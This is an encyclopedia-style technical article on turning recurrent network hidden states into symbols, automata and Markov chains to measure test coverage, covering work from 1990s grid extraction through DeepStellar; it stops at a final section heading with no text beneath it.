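# Symbolic abstraction of hidden-state dynamics for testing neural sequence models

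## Recurrent networks, hidden states and test coverage

Symbolic abstraction of hidden-state dynamics is a family of methods for examining neural networks that process a sequence one element at a time, such as the words of a review or the frames of a recording. Such a network carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. The methods divide the range of those numbers into a few labelled regions, so that a run of the network becomes a string of labels that a person or a program can count, compare or model with a small state machine. In the 1990s, researchers used the idea to extract finite automata from small trained networks. Du, Xie and colleagues (2018) brought it into software testing in *Deep Cruiser*, where they used the share of regions that a set of tests reaches to measure how much of the network's behaviour those tests exercise.

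### How the hidden state changes

The simplest recurrent neural network computes its new hidden state from the current input x_t and the hidden state h_(t-1) of the step before. *Recurrent Memory Array Structures* (2016) gives the update in one line:

```
h_t = tanh(W x_t + U h_(t-1) + b)
```

W and U are tables of weights, b is a vector of constants, and tanh maps every entry to a value between −1 and 1. Training sets W, U and b, which stay the same at every step. The starting state h_0 is usually all zeros. The rule has no randomness, so an input sequence determines the whole sequence of hidden states, called its trajectory.

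A recurrent network whose state is a single number can illustrate the mechanism without matrices. Suppose the state is updated by h_t = 0.5 h_(t-1) + x_t, with h_0 = 0 and every input either +1 or −1. The inputs +1, +1, −1 give the states 1, 1.5 and −0.25. The first input contributes 1 to the first state, 0.5 to the second and 0.25 to the third, and its contribution halves again at every later step.

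Plain recurrent networks are hard to train on long sequences partly because the influence of early inputs fades in this way. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, adds a second vector, the cell state c_t, in which values can last longer. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Coverage Guided Testing for Recurrent Neural Networks*, the paper that introduced the testing tool testRNN, define it with equations equivalent to these, where v_t is the previous output h_(t-1) and the current input x_t joined into one vector:

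```
Forget gate:  f_t = σ(W_f v_t + b_f)
Input gate:   i_t = σ(W_i v_t + b_i)
Output gate:  o_t = σ(W_o v_t + b_o)
New term:     n_t = tanh(W_c v_t + b_c)
Cell state:   c_t = f_t ∗ c_(t-1) + i_t ∗ n_t
Output:       h_t = o_t ∗ tanh(c_t)
```

Here σ maps each entry into the range from 0 to 1, and ∗ multiplies entry by entry. The forget gate f_t sets how much of each entry of the old cell state is kept, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The input gate i_t sets how much of the newly computed tanh term is added. The cell state c_t is the sum of these two parts and serves as long-term memory. The output gate o_t sets how much of that memory appears in the output h_t, the short-term memory, which goes both to later layers and to the next step. For example, if one entry of the old cell state is 2, the forget gate is 0.9, the input gate is 0.5 and the new term is 0.8, the new cell state is 0.9 × 2 + 0.5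 × 0.8 = 2.2. With the output gate at 0.5, the output is 0.5 × tanh(2.2), or about 0.49. An LSTM passes both c_t and h_t to the next step, but "hidden state" usually means h_t.

Some newer designs are also recurrent. State-space models such as Mamba, which Xie and Alanwar (2026) analyse in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, update each entry of their state by h_t = a_t h_(t-1) + u_t, with a_t between 0 and 1. The one-number network is the case where a_t is always 0.5 and u_t is the input.

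### Coverage, and what it misses over time

In ordinary software testing, coverage is the share of a given set of program elements that a test suite exercises at least once. In a program with two consecutive if-statements and no else branches, one test that makes both conditions true executes every line, which is full statement coverage. Full branch coverage requires both outcomes of each condition, so it needs a second test. Path coverage counts every route through the program. This program has four routes, and one with twenty such if-statements has about a million. Full coverage under a stricter criterion shows more thorough testing but takes more tests. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 89 papers, traces the coverage criteria for neural networks back to these three.

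Line coverage is a poor measure of testing for neural networks because almost every input runs the same code and only the numbers differ. Neuron coverage instead measures the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. In *DeepXplore* (2017), ten randomly picked inputs executed 100% of the code lines for every network in the study, but neuron coverage never rose above 34%, and it was at most 1.5% for the networks trained on ImageNet photographs. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) generalise neuron coverage by dividing the network into units, scoring each unit by the values it took over the test suite, and averaging the scores. Their results for transformer language models are discouraging, since inputs that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than inputs with mere noise.

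Neuron coverage has a further problem for recurrent networks. It discards the order of events because a neuron counts as covered if it is active in at least one state. The one-number network has states 1 and −0.5 when given +1 and then −1, and states −1 and 0.5 when the inputs are reversed. With a threshold of zero, the single neuron is active at some point in both runs, so either run alone achieves full neuron coverage, although the two end on opposite sides of zero.

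The ordinary coverage criteria can be applied to a recurrent network by unrolling it and treating each time step as a separate layer. Du and colleagues object that inputs of different lengths then produce networks with different numbers of layers, so the list of things to cover changes from test to test. Guo and colleagues add that an unrolled layer has no fixed role, because the fifth layer, for example, processes whatever comes fifth in the input.

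### Testing and verification

Testing runs a network on a finite sample of inputs, so it can reveal defects but cannot prove that the network handles untested inputs correctly. Verification aims to prove a property for every input in a stated set. For recurrent classifiers, the usual goal is to prove that the network's answer stays the same for every sequence within a distance ε of a given sequence at each time step (Lin and Hong, 2026, *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*).

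Their verifier computes a range that must contain each hidden value for every permitted input, and carries these ranges forward step by step. At the end it compares the lowest possible score of the correct class with the highest possible score of every other class. If the correct class's score is still higher, the network is guaranteed to be robust for those inputs. If not, the network may still be robust, because the computed ranges are wider than the true ones and the excess feeds into every later step. In an illustration by Lin and Hong, the correct class has a lower bound of 0.18 and a rival has an upper bound of 0.21, so the result is inconclusive. Splitting one neuron's range at zero gives bounds of 0.23 against 0.19 for one half and 0.27 against 0.17 for the other, which proves robustness. If the verifier uses up its permitted splits before it finds a proof, it returns "Unknown".

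Most verifiers handle inputs of a given length and need more computation as that length grows. For simple recurrences, Xie and Alanwar avoid this by finding an interval that the state can never leave. In the one-number network, with inputs between −1 and 1, the interval is centred on 0 and has radius 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. A state inside [−2, 2] therefore always stays there, which no number of test runs could prove.

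Proofs of that kind are rarely so easy for a trained LSTM, which is the argument for systematic testing. Most coverage-guided tools repeat the same loop. They pick an input from a pool of existing ones, called seeds, and alter it slightly to make a mutant. Du and colleagues, who tested a speech recogniser, added white noise to recordings or changed their volume and speed. The tool then runs the mutant and applies an oracle, the rule that decides whether it passes or fails. In Du and colleagues' version, a passing mutant that increases coverage joins the pool, and the loop starts again.

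It is hard to define a test oracle, the rule for deciding whether an output is correct, because newly generated inputs have no labels. The standard solution is to assume that a small change to an input leaves the correct answer unchanged. In Huang and colleagues' version, a mutant (the changed input) fails if it lies within a fixed distance of its seed (the original) and the network classifies the two differently. The distance is chosen on the assumption that a person could not tell the two apart, and a mutant that fails is called an adversarial sample. The rule misses some errors. For example, a mutant passes if the network gives it the same wrong label as its seed.

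Huang and colleagues also distinguish debug testing, which looks for failures, from operational testing, which estimates a system's reliability in normal use. They classify coverage-guided testing as debug testing. A test suite built to trigger rare behaviour contains more unusual inputs than users would supply, so its failure rate is not the rate users would see.

### Automata and Markov chains

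Researchers in this field often use two kinds of small machine as stand-ins for a network. One is the finite automaton, which has finitely many states and chooses its next state based only on its current state and the next input symbol. For example, a two-state automaton can track whether the number of −1s so far is even or odd. It starts in the "even" state, switches states when the input is −1, and stays in the same state when the input is +1.

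A Markov chain also has a set of states, but it moves between them with fixed probabilities instead of in response to inputs, and these probabilities depend only on the current state. For example, a chain with two states, P and N, might stay in P with probability 0.9 and move from P to N with probability 0.1. From N, it stays or moves to P with probability 0.5 each. In the long run, this chain spends five sixths of its time in P, because moves from P to N must be as frequent as moves from N to P.

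Estimating such a chain from data requires only counting transitions. In the string PPPNP, two of the three transitions from P lead back to P and one leads to N, so the estimated probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3. The only transition from N leads to P, so its estimated probability is 1, which shows that estimates from short strings can be unreliable.

### From trajectories to symbols

Turning a network into strings of this kind follows much the same recipe everywhere:

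1. Run the network on a body of inputs, often its training data, and record the trajectories.
2. Reduce each hidden state to fewer numbers, if it has too many to cut up directly.
3. Cut the range of those numbers into regions. Each region is an abstract state, and the number of labels is the alphabet size, written |Γ|.
4. Replace every recorded value by the label of its region.
5. Count the labels, or the strings of labels, that appear, or fit an automaton or a Markov chain to them.

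The methods differ mainly in the middle steps. Du and colleagues use principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the recorded states vary most. They keep k of these directions and divide each into m equal intervals, which makes m^k grid cells. Tiňo, Hammer and Bodén, in *Markovian bias of neural-based architectures with feedback connections*, choose M reference points, assign every state to the nearest one, and count the input symbols that come next after each point. Huang and colleagues reduce the whole state vector to one number per step and divide the resulting curve.

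Any such partition loses information. Two hidden states in the same region may move to different regions on the same next input, so the region's label does not always determine what follows. The fitted machine can also combine transitions from different runs into a path that the network never takes. Du and colleagues acknowledge this by describing their model as an over-approximation of the observed behaviour.

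### The recipe on one number

The one-number network needs no reduction, and its states all lie strictly between −2 and 2. Dividing that range at zero gives a negative part, N, and a positive part, P. Half of the previous state always lies strictly between −1 and 1, so it cannot outweigh an input of +1 or −1. The sign of h_t is therefore the sign of x_t, and the symbol records only the latest input.

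Now cut the range into four equal cells: a from −2 to −1, b from −1 to 0, c from 0 to 1, and d from 1 to 2. After an input of +1 the state lands in d if the previous state was positive and in c if it was negative. Since the previous state's sign gives the previous input, the cell records the last two inputs. A run of six steps looks like this:

| Step | Input | Hidden state | Two cells | Four cells |
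|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 1 | P | on the c/d border |
| 2 | +1 | 1.5 | P | d |
| 3 | −1 | −0.25 | N | b |
| 4 | +1 | 0.875 | P | c |
| 5 | −1 | −0.5625 | N | b |
| 6 | −1 | −1.28125 | N | a |

The pattern continues because the state is x_t + x_(t-1)/2 + x_(t-2)/4 and so on. The k most recent terms determine the centre of one of 2^k equal cells, and all the older terms together are too small to move the state out of that cell. From step k onwards, 2^k cells therefore give exactly the last k inputs, so each extra step of memory doubles the alphabet.

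A coverage figure therefore depends on how many cells the state space is cut into. The run in the table scores 100% with two cells and with four, but it visits only four of eight cells and three of sixteen, leaving out the early states that fall on a border. Suppose the network controls a device that misbehaves after three inputs of −1 in a row, when the state is below −1.5. A test suite can cover all four cells without producing that case, as this run does, but a suite that covers all eight must produce it.

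Four cells give 16 ordered pairs of successive labels, but each cell has only two possible successors, so 8 of the pairs can never occur. If coverage is measured against all 16 pairs, no test suite can exceed 50%.

The one-number network is untrained, but its cells still group histories by their recent inputs. Tiňo and colleagues prove that this holds for any network whose update is a contraction, meaning that when two states receive the same input, the distance between them shrinks to at most ρ times its previous value, for some fixed ρ below 1. After n shared inputs, the distance is at most ρ^n times the width of the state space. In the worked example, this bound is 4 × 0.5^n, which is less than 0.004 after ten steps. One of their models is the same network, shifted and rescaled so that its state runs from 0 to 1. The state's binary digits are then the past inputs, newest first, with −1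 written as 0.

Recurrent networks are commonly contractive when training begins, because they are usually initialized with small random weights. Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková, in *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks*, found that the clusters of hidden states in such untrained networks already correspond to recent-input contexts, well enough to build a predictive model from them. *Recurrent Neural Networks with Small Weights Implement Definite Memory Machines* proves that a machine with a fixed, finite memory of recent inputs can approximate any contractive network arbitrarily closely, and that any such machine can be simulated by a contractive network.

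Tidy clusters are therefore weak evidence that a network has learned anything. Tiňo and colleagues recommend comparing a trained network with models extracted from it before training, as a null baseline. Stronger evidence would be regions that track whether the number of −1s is even or odd, as the even-or-odd automaton does, on sequences of any length. Two histories can differ in this respect yet agree on their last hundred inputs, and a contraction brings such histories so close together that no finite set of intervals can separate them. If a trained network's regions do separate them, that structure must have come from training.

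## Grid quantisation of small networks in the 1990s

The first networks that researchers turned into state machines were tiny and classified strings of 0s and 1s as valid or invalid. The set of valid strings is a formal language. It is regular if some finite automaton recognises it, meaning the automaton reads each string symbol by symbol and ends in an accepting state exactly when the string is valid. Regular languages made good test cases because researchers knew the correct automaton in advance and could compare it with the one they extracted from the network.

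Many studies used seven languages that Masaru Tomita proposed in 1982, the Tomita grammars. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, list their rules:

| Grammar | Valid strings | States in the smallest automaton |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only 1s | 2 |
| 2 | The pair 10, repeated any number of times | 3 |
| 3 | An even run of 0s follows every odd run of 1s | 5 |
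| 4 | No 000 anywhere | 4 |
| 5 | An even number of 0s and an even number of 1s | 4 |
| 6 | The number of 0s minus the number of 1s is a multiple of 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s, where any run may be empty | 5 |

The count includes any rejecting state that the automaton can never leave, such as the state it reaches after reading 000 in grammar 4.

Lee Giles and colleagues published a method for extracting such automata in 1992, and Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, measured how good the extracted machines were. Their networks were "second-order", which means that the update multiplies hidden units by input units:

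```
S_i(t+1) = g( Σ_j,k  W_ijk · S_j(t) · I_k(t) )
```

S_j is the value of hidden unit j, and g maps each result to the range from 0 to 1. Each input symbol has its own input unit I_k, which is 1 when that symbol arrives and 0 otherwise. The network therefore applies one table of weights to the hidden state when it reads a 0 and another when it reads a 1, much as an automaton looks up its next state from its current state and the input. One hidden unit also serves as the output, and the network accepts the string if that unit is above 0.5 at the end.

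### From cells to a machine

Omlin and Giles noticed that the hidden states of a trained network tended to form clumps, and they guessed that groups of clumps corresponded to the states of an automaton. Their procedure finds them with a grid:

1. Divide the range of each of the N hidden units into q equal intervals, which cuts the space into q^N cells.
2. Find the cell that contains the network's initial hidden state. This cell is the start state of the machine.
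3. From that hidden state, feed the network each possible input symbol and record which cell the new hidden state lands in.
4. If the cell is new, add it to the machine and keep the hidden state that reached it as its representative. If the search has visited the cell before, record the transition and follow that path no further.
5. Repeat from each new representative in order of discovery, so that the search tries all short strings before longer ones (a breadth-first search). Stop when every state has a transition for every symbol.
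6. Minimise the machine with a standard algorithm that merges states whenever no further input could tell them apart.

In their worked example, a network with two hidden units and q = 3 has nine cells. The search finishes without visiting all of them and returns a machine that accepts exactly the strings without 000. Minimisation then gives the four-state automaton of grammar 4.

The extracted machine depends on q. For a harder test, Omlin and Giles generated a random ten-state automaton and trained 25 networks, each with eight hidden units, on each of five sets of labelled strings. They extracted machines with every q from 2 to 10 and discarded those that misclassified any training string. This often left several machines for the same network. In one case q = 3 recovered the original automaton, while q = 6 and q = 8 gave larger machines that also fitted all 1,000 training strings but made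 mistakes on others. Omlin and Giles therefore proposed raising q from 2 and keeping the first machine that fits the training set. In their experiments, this was always the smallest machine that fitted. The table gives average error rates on 1,000 random strings of length 1,000.

| Training strings | Network | Smallest fitting machine | Other fitting machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.59% | 0.02% | 4.41% |
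| 700 | 7.68% | 0.92% | 6.79% |
| 300 | 25.89% | 12.39% | 24.93% |
| 100 | 47.47% | 37.38% | 40.82% |
| 50 | 60.24% | 41.70% | 40.97% |

The smallest extracted machine outperforms the network it came from because the network's hidden states drift away from their clusters on long strings. The machine cannot drift, since each step puts it in one of a fixed list of states. This helps someone who wants to recover the language, but it makes the machine less useful for testing the network, because extraction has removed the errors a tester is looking for.

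### The cost of the grid

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of hidden units. With q = 2, a network of 10 units has 2^10 = 1,024 cells, and one of 100 units has 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30. With q = 3, the counts are 59,049 and about 5 × 10^47. A computer that checked a billion cells per second would need about 40 trillion years to check 2^100 cells.

The search visits only the cells it reaches from the start state. These may be few if the hidden states form tight clumps, which is how Omlin and Giles could use q = 10 on eight units, a grid of 100 million cells. But they also observed that on large test sets, especially ones with many long strings, the network entered many more cells than the extraction had visited. The extracted machine has no states for those cells.

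Other researchers grouped the recorded hidden states directly. In k-means clustering, the user picks a number K and the algorithm places K centres. It then assigns each hidden state to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats these two steps until the groups settle. Hierarchical clustering starts with each hidden state in its own group and repeatedly merges the closest groups. A self-organising map arranges its reference points in a sheet and, for each recorded hidden state, pulls the nearest point and its neighbours on the sheet towards it. All three methods group only the recorded states, not the empty parts of the space, so the number of abstract states no longer grows with the number of hidden units. The user still has to choose how many groups to keep. For k-means, the usual advice, given in Marzouk's *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability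 of Finite State Machines* (2020), is to set K generously and let minimisation remove the surplus.

### One cell, two successors

A cell or cluster that is too large can contain hidden states that respond differently to the same later inputs. Suppose a network trained on grammar 4 has one group of hidden states for strings that end in a single 0 and another for strings that end in two, and both groups fall in the same cell. After another 0, the first group stays in the cell and the second moves to the rejecting region. The cell has two successors on the same input, so the extracted machine looks non-deterministic even though the network is deterministic.

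The breadth-first search misses the conflict because it follows only the hidden state that reached the cell first. Here that state comes from a string with one 0. The next 0 leads back to the same cell, so the search records a loop, and the resulting machine accepts any number of 0s in a row. Methods that sample transitions from many strings record both successors and usually keep the more frequent one. In this example they make the same mistake, because a string must go from one 0 to two before it can reach a third, so the loop is always at least as common as the exit. More data would not correct this, so the cell has to be split.

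Wang and colleagues measured how often clustering avoids these problems. For each Tomita grammar, they trained ten second-order networks with different random initial hidden states on strings of 3 to 15 symbols. They then ran k-means on each network with every K from 3 to 15, kept the most frequent transitions and minimised the resulting machine. Each of the 130 extractions per grammar counted as a success only if the machine classified every test string correctly. The success rate was 100% for grammar 1, 50% for grammar 3 and 75% on average.

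Some of the failures follow from the design, because K clusters can give a machine at most K states. Grammars 3 and 7 need five states, so K = 3 and K = 4 could not succeed there. The successful machines had six states for grammar 3 and seven for grammar 7, because they also encoded the minimum string length in the training data. Above about K = 8, accuracy was much higher and varied less between networks. Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, later extracted faithful automata for all seven grammars by merging compatible states instead of choosing a number of clusters beforehand.

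An extracted machine can recover the correct grammar without accurately describing the network's behaviour, as one of Wang and colleagues' comparisons shows. After 70 passes through the training data, a network trained on grammar 4 classified all the short test strings correctly but fewer than 1% of a sample of strings of length 200. The machine extracted from it classified all of the long strings correctly, so it disagreed with the network on more than 99% of them.

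### The grid on gated networks

In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) tried Omlin and Giles's grid on the kinds of network that had since become standard. They trained 54 two-layer networks, half of them LSTMs and half GRUs (gated recurrent units, a simpler relative of the LSTM), on random regular languages whose smallest automata had five or ten states. They used q = 2, the coarsest grid possible, and stopped each run after 50 seconds, before any had finished. The following results are for five-state targets with three input symbols, with three networks per row.

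| Network | Units per layer | States found before the time limit | Strings of length 10 that the partial machine could process |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 50 | 3,107 to 3,109 | 31% |
| LSTM | 100 | 2,225 to 2,275 | 8% |
| LSTM | 500 | 584 to 601 | 0% |
| GRU | 50 | 4,485 to 4,558 | 51% |
| GRU | 100 | 3,184 to 3,197 | 4% |
| GRU | 500 | 1,200 to 1,225 | 0% |

These counts measure how far the search had got when time ran out. The largest networks have the smallest machines only because each step took longer to compute. In a separate run with a limit of 1,000 seconds, the machines often passed 60,000 states but were still incomplete, and they could process almost no strings of length 1,000.

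On the strings that the longer runs did cover, the machines often agreed with the network more than 99% of the time. Weiss and colleagues point out that this may mean little. Even their smallest networks had 2^50 (about 10^15) cells by their count, so nearly every hidden state the search reached may have had its own cell, in which case the machine simply stores the network's answers. Small machines did exist for many of these networks, since their own method, which learns by querying the network, recovered the exact target language in 36 of the 54 cases with a 30-second limit.

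K-means clustering also worked poorly on harder languages. Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM and a GRU to recognise balanced parentheses mixed with letters, then clustered the hidden states, trying values of K up to 100. The best extracted machines roughly handled parentheses nested three deep, but also accepted some unbalanced strings. For an LSTM that recognised simple email addresses with 100% accuracy on its training and test sets, k-means produced a machine that rejected every string.

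### Kolen's objection

Grid quantisation is computationally demanding in practice, but John Kolen had already argued in *Fool's Gold* that extracting states from a network at all could mislead. In automata theory, two situations count as the same state only if they lead to the same outputs for every possible future input. Grids and clustering algorithms instead group hidden states by distance, which Kolen considers a poor substitute for two reasons.

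Nearby hidden states can move apart exponentially fast. Kolen took a network with three hidden units and no input, and ran it from a thousand starting points within a ball of radius 0.01. The network outputs A or B depending on the sign of the first unit. After ten steps all the runs still gave the same output, but by step 17 their outputs differed, and by step 50 their states had spread over the whole region that the network can occupy. A network like this will eventually scatter the states in one cell over several others, however small the cells are. The extracted machine's transitions then seem random, and Kolen thinks it is probably intractable to tell such a machine from a deterministic one with many states.

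The second reason is that the observer's choice of regions affects how complex the behaviour looks. Kolen imagines a dot on a spinning wheel and an observer who checks at regular intervals whether it is on the left or the right. Each turn gives a run of r's and then a run of l's, whose lengths differ by at most one. The strings from wheels of all speeds together form a context-free language. A machine with a stack can recognise it, but a finite automaton cannot, since it would have to count r's without limit to match them with the l's. If the observer divides the circle into three regions, there are three run lengths to match and a single stack is no longer enough, although the motion is the same. The example proves less about a single trained network than it may seem to, because the unlimited counting arises only when the observer pools wheels of every speed, and any one wheel produces at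 most three different pairs of run lengths. It still shows that the complexity of a string of symbols can come from the partition.

A third difficulty is that some of the structure exists before training. Tiňo and colleagues found that untrained networks group their hidden states by recent inputs, and Kolen (1994) had earlier reported a similar result in *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space*. Kolen used the Reber grammar, a small automaton from psychology experiments on unconscious learning. The last two symbols determine its current state. He fed all the Reber strings of up to eight symbols to an untrained network with two hidden units and random weights. The hidden states clustered by the last two symbols, so the clusters corresponded to the states of the grammar. Earlier researchers had trained networks on this grammar and credited the clusters to training. Like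 Tiňo and colleagues, Kolen attributed the clusters to contraction, and he thought that training mainly adjusts how the network reads them out.

### Replies

Some early responses removed the drift by changing the network. Zeng and colleagues replaced the smooth squashing function with a step function when the network classifies strings, so that its hidden state can take only finitely many values. Das and Mozer built clustering into training. Both groups reported better accuracy on new strings, but neither method helps a tester who has to describe a finished network without changing it.

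Wang and colleagues offer their 130 extractions per grammar as evidence against Kolen, because a large enough K gave the correct machine whatever the initial hidden state. This answers only part of the objection, because Kolen was concerned with neighbouring hidden states inside one network. Wang and colleagues trained a separate network from each initial state, so they tested whether training is sensitive to its starting point.

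Wang and colleagues' results better address the point about untrained clusters, because no Tomita grammar depends only on the last few symbols. Grammar 5 requires tracking whether symbol counts are even or odd, which a contraction cannot do. After 750 passes through the training data, the machine they extracted for this grammar classified only 67% of strings of length 200 correctly. After 800 passes, both the network and the machine classified all of them correctly. The structure that clustering found appeared when the network learned the task.

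Mike Casey's 1996 proof is the main theoretical reply. Ginn, Palmer and Hulden (2026), in *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers*, summarise it as showing that a network that robustly models a regular language must organise its hidden states to correspond with the language's automaton. "Robustly" here means despite small disturbances to the hidden state. The intuition is that if two input histories require different answers later, their hidden states cannot be arbitrarily close, because a small disturbance could then turn one into the other. Hidden states that correspond to different automaton states must therefore lie in regions with gaps between them.

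For such a network, the scattering Kolen described cannot mix the relevant regions, and a fine enough partition will separate them. But the theorem does not show which networks are robust, and good test scores do not establish robustness. Omlin and Giles's best-trained networks made errors on 0.84% of strings of up to 15 symbols and about 4.6% of strings of length 100. The email network made no errors on its test set, yet Weiss and colleagues found that it accepted "25.net" as an address.

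### Clustering in 2026

Chraibi Kaadoud, Rougier and Alexandre (2019) pointed out in *Knowledge extraction from the learning of sequences* that most of this work used the Tomita grammars, which are far from realistic data. Ginn and colleagues applied clustering to real words, with the aim of building finite-state transducers. These are automata that write output symbols as they read, and they can turn "run" plus a tag for the third person singular into "runs". Experts can write a transducer by hand, but it takes about forty hours.

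Ginn and colleagues used a simple one-layer recurrent network because earlier work had found gated networks harder to convert. They trained it to predict each output symbol from the current hidden state and the next input symbol, with a penalty on weights that stretch the distances between hidden states. The penalty works against the kind of divergence that Kolen described. They then clustered the hidden states with k-means. When a cluster led to different successors on the same input, and each transition occurred often enough, they trained a small classifier to split the cluster. They dropped rare conflicting transitions.

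On inflecting words in 22 languages, the extracted transducers averaged 76% accuracy, against 90% for hand-written transducers, and beat the best older learning algorithm in 21 languages. On converting spelling to pronunciation in 15 languages, they averaged only 33%, mainly because a network that reads from left to right must output a sound for the "c" in "cat" or "cent" before reading the next letter. On modernising historical spellings in seven languages, they averaged 51% and beat the older algorithms in four.

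Clustering therefore still works on simple networks trained with extraction in mind, when the output depends mostly on what came earlier in the string. Ginn and colleagues scored the transducers against the correct words rather than the network's outputs. That suits their purpose, because they use the network only to build the transducer, and Kolen had conceded that his objections matter little when an engineer discards the network after extraction. Even in this setting, the number of abstract states is a poor guide to the complexity of the task. For Cebuano, the extracted and handwritten transducers were both 86.5% accurate, but the extracted one had 280 states and the handwritten one had 30.

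## DeepStellar and the Markov chain of grid cells

Networks in practical use have far larger hidden states than those that researchers trained on the Tomita grammars. Mozilla's speech recogniser DeepSpeech 0.3.0 carries 2,048 numbers from step to step, so dividing each number's range into even two intervals would give 2^2048 cells. In *DeepCruiser*, Du, Xie and colleagues (2018) recorded about 90 billion numbers by running DeepSpeech on a fifth of its training data, and they considered clustering too slow at that scale. They returned to Omlin and Giles's grid, but applied it to a few combinations of the numbers instead of to each number separately. *DeepStellar* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2019) turned the occupied cells into a Markov chain and used it to measure test coverage and detect adversarial samples.

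### Building the chain

The construction in DeepStellar has four steps:

1. Run the network on its training inputs and record the trajectories. Du and colleagues used 193,284 recordings for two versions of DeepSpeech. For two small networks that recognise handwritten digits, an LSTM and a GRU, they used the 60,000 training images of the MNIST collection.
2. Reduce each hidden state to k coordinates, its first k principal components.
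3. Cut the range between the smallest and largest recorded value of each coordinate into m equal intervals. This gives m^k cells, and each occupied cell is an abstract state.
4. Count the recorded moves between cells, including moves that stay in the same cell, and turn the counts into probabilities:

```
Pr(a, b) = (recorded moves from cell a to cell b) / (all recorded moves that start in cell a)
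```

The paper illustrates the last step with three trajectories on a grid of four cells. These runs give the same chain as the paper's example:

```
Run 1:  s0 → s1 → s2
Run 2:  s0 → s1 → s3 → s3
Run 3:  s0 → s1 → s1 → s0
```

All three moves from s0 go to s1, so that transition has probability 1. The four moves from s1 go to four different cells, so each has probability 1/4. The one move from s3 stays there, with probability 1. No run leaves s2, so the chain has no probabilities for transitions from s2.

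The network is deterministic, so the 1/4 reflects the mixture of inputs in the training data and the differences between hidden states in the same cell. The 2018 version also divided the inputs into groups and computed separate probabilities for each group, which makes the model a Markov decision process instead of a Markov chain. In the four-cell example, one group of inputs leads from s1 to s2 or s3 with probability 1/2 each, and another accounts for the moves to s0 and s1. DeepStellar leaves the inputs out of the model. *A Quantitative Analysis Framework for Recurrent Neural Network*, a shorter paper about the tool by Du, Xie and colleagues, lists putting them back as future work.

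Principal component analysis keeps the grid manageable because k can be 3 even when the hidden state has thousands of numbers. The recorded runs also leave many cells empty, especially in fine grids:

| k, m | Cells in grid | Occupied cells, DeepSpeech 0.1.1 | Transitions, DeepSpeech 0.1.1 | Occupied cells, MNIST LSTM | Transitions, MNIST LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 5 | 125 | 107 | 1,416 | 109 | 938 |
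| 3, 10 | 1,000 | 595 | 13,643 | 632 | 6,186 |
| 3, 80 | 512,000 | 183,724 | 18,408,782 | 78,259 | 200,567 |
| 6, 10 | 1,000,000 | 65,550 | 2,567,944 | 24,276 | 96,749 |
| 6, 40 | 4,096,000,000 | 15,804,002 | 38,324,511 | 194,765 | 213,978 |

With the finest grid, the chain for the MNIST LSTM has 1.1 transitions per occupied cell. Most cells therefore have at most one recorded successor, and the chain is close to a list of the training runs. With k = 3 and m = 10, the chain has about ten transitions per cell, so it combines many runs.

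The reduction to k coordinates can discard a direction that determines the network's answer, even if hidden states vary little along it, and these counts don't measure that loss. Golshanrad and Faghih (2024) suspect that combining this reduction with a fixed grid loses patterns, and their *DeepCover* uses clusters instead.

### The five coverage criteria

DeepStellar compares what the tests visit with what the training inputs visited. Let S_M be the set of cells that the training inputs visited and S_T the set that the tests visit, and let D_M and D_T be the corresponding sets of transitions. Vertical bars give the size of a set, ∩ gives the members that two sets share, and w is a weight:

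```
Basic state coverage          =  |S_T ∩ S_M| / |S_M|
Weighted state coverage       =  (sum of w over S_T ∩ S_M) / (sum of w over S_M)
n-step boundary coverage      =  |S_T ∩ B_n| / |B_n|
Basic transition coverage     =  |D_T ∩ D_M| / |D_M|
Weighted transition coverage  =  (sum of w over D_T ∩ D_M) / (sum of w over D_M)
```

B_n contains the cells that no training input visited but that lie at most n steps from a visited cell. One step is a move to an adjacent interval along one axis, so a diagonal neighbour in three dimensions is three steps away. By default, the weight of a cell is its share of the recorded hidden states and the weight of a transition is its probability.

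Suppose a test suite for the four-cell chain has one test, which follows s0 → s1 → s2. It visits three of the four cells, so basic state coverage is 75%. The three runs contain eleven hidden states, with four in s0, four in s1, one in s2 and two in s3. If all eleven are different, weighted state coverage is 9/11, or 82%. The test makes two of the six recorded transitions, so basic transition coverage is 33%. Weighted transition coverage is (1 + 1/4)/3, or 42%. The denominator is 3 because the outgoing probabilities of s0, s1 and s3 each sum to 1, so these cells count equally however often the training runs left them.

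Weighting cells by frequency makes high coverage easy to reach. On DeepSpeech 0.1.1 with k = 3 and m = 10, a set of 100 ordinary recordings reached 99.7% weighted state coverage but only 67.9% basic state coverage, so further tests could barely raise the weighted score. Du and colleagues also tried inverted weights, which favour rare cells and transitions, and found them about as sensitive to new tests as the basic criteria.

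Four of the five criteria count only cells or transitions that occurred in training. At least one input reaches each of them, so a score of 100% is possible in principle. The training set itself therefore scores 100%, although it contains no inputs that are new to the network.

Boundary coverage is the exception, and it stayed close to zero. Adding 1,100 adversarial recordings never raised it above 0.2% for DeepSpeech 0.1.1, and adding 10,000 adversarial images raised it to at most 1.5% for the MNIST LSTM. Du and colleagues conclude that boundary cells are hard to reach, but some may be unreachable. The grid is a box around the recorded states, and it may have corners that no input can reach. Until someone identifies the unreachable cells, a boundary score of 1.5% could mean either poor testing or nearly complete testing. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single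 and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies which hidden states are feasible, but only for networks with discrete inputs. Applying this to audio would require either converting the audio to discrete values or having a verifier compute a region guaranteed to contain every reachable state.

### Does coverage respond to errors?

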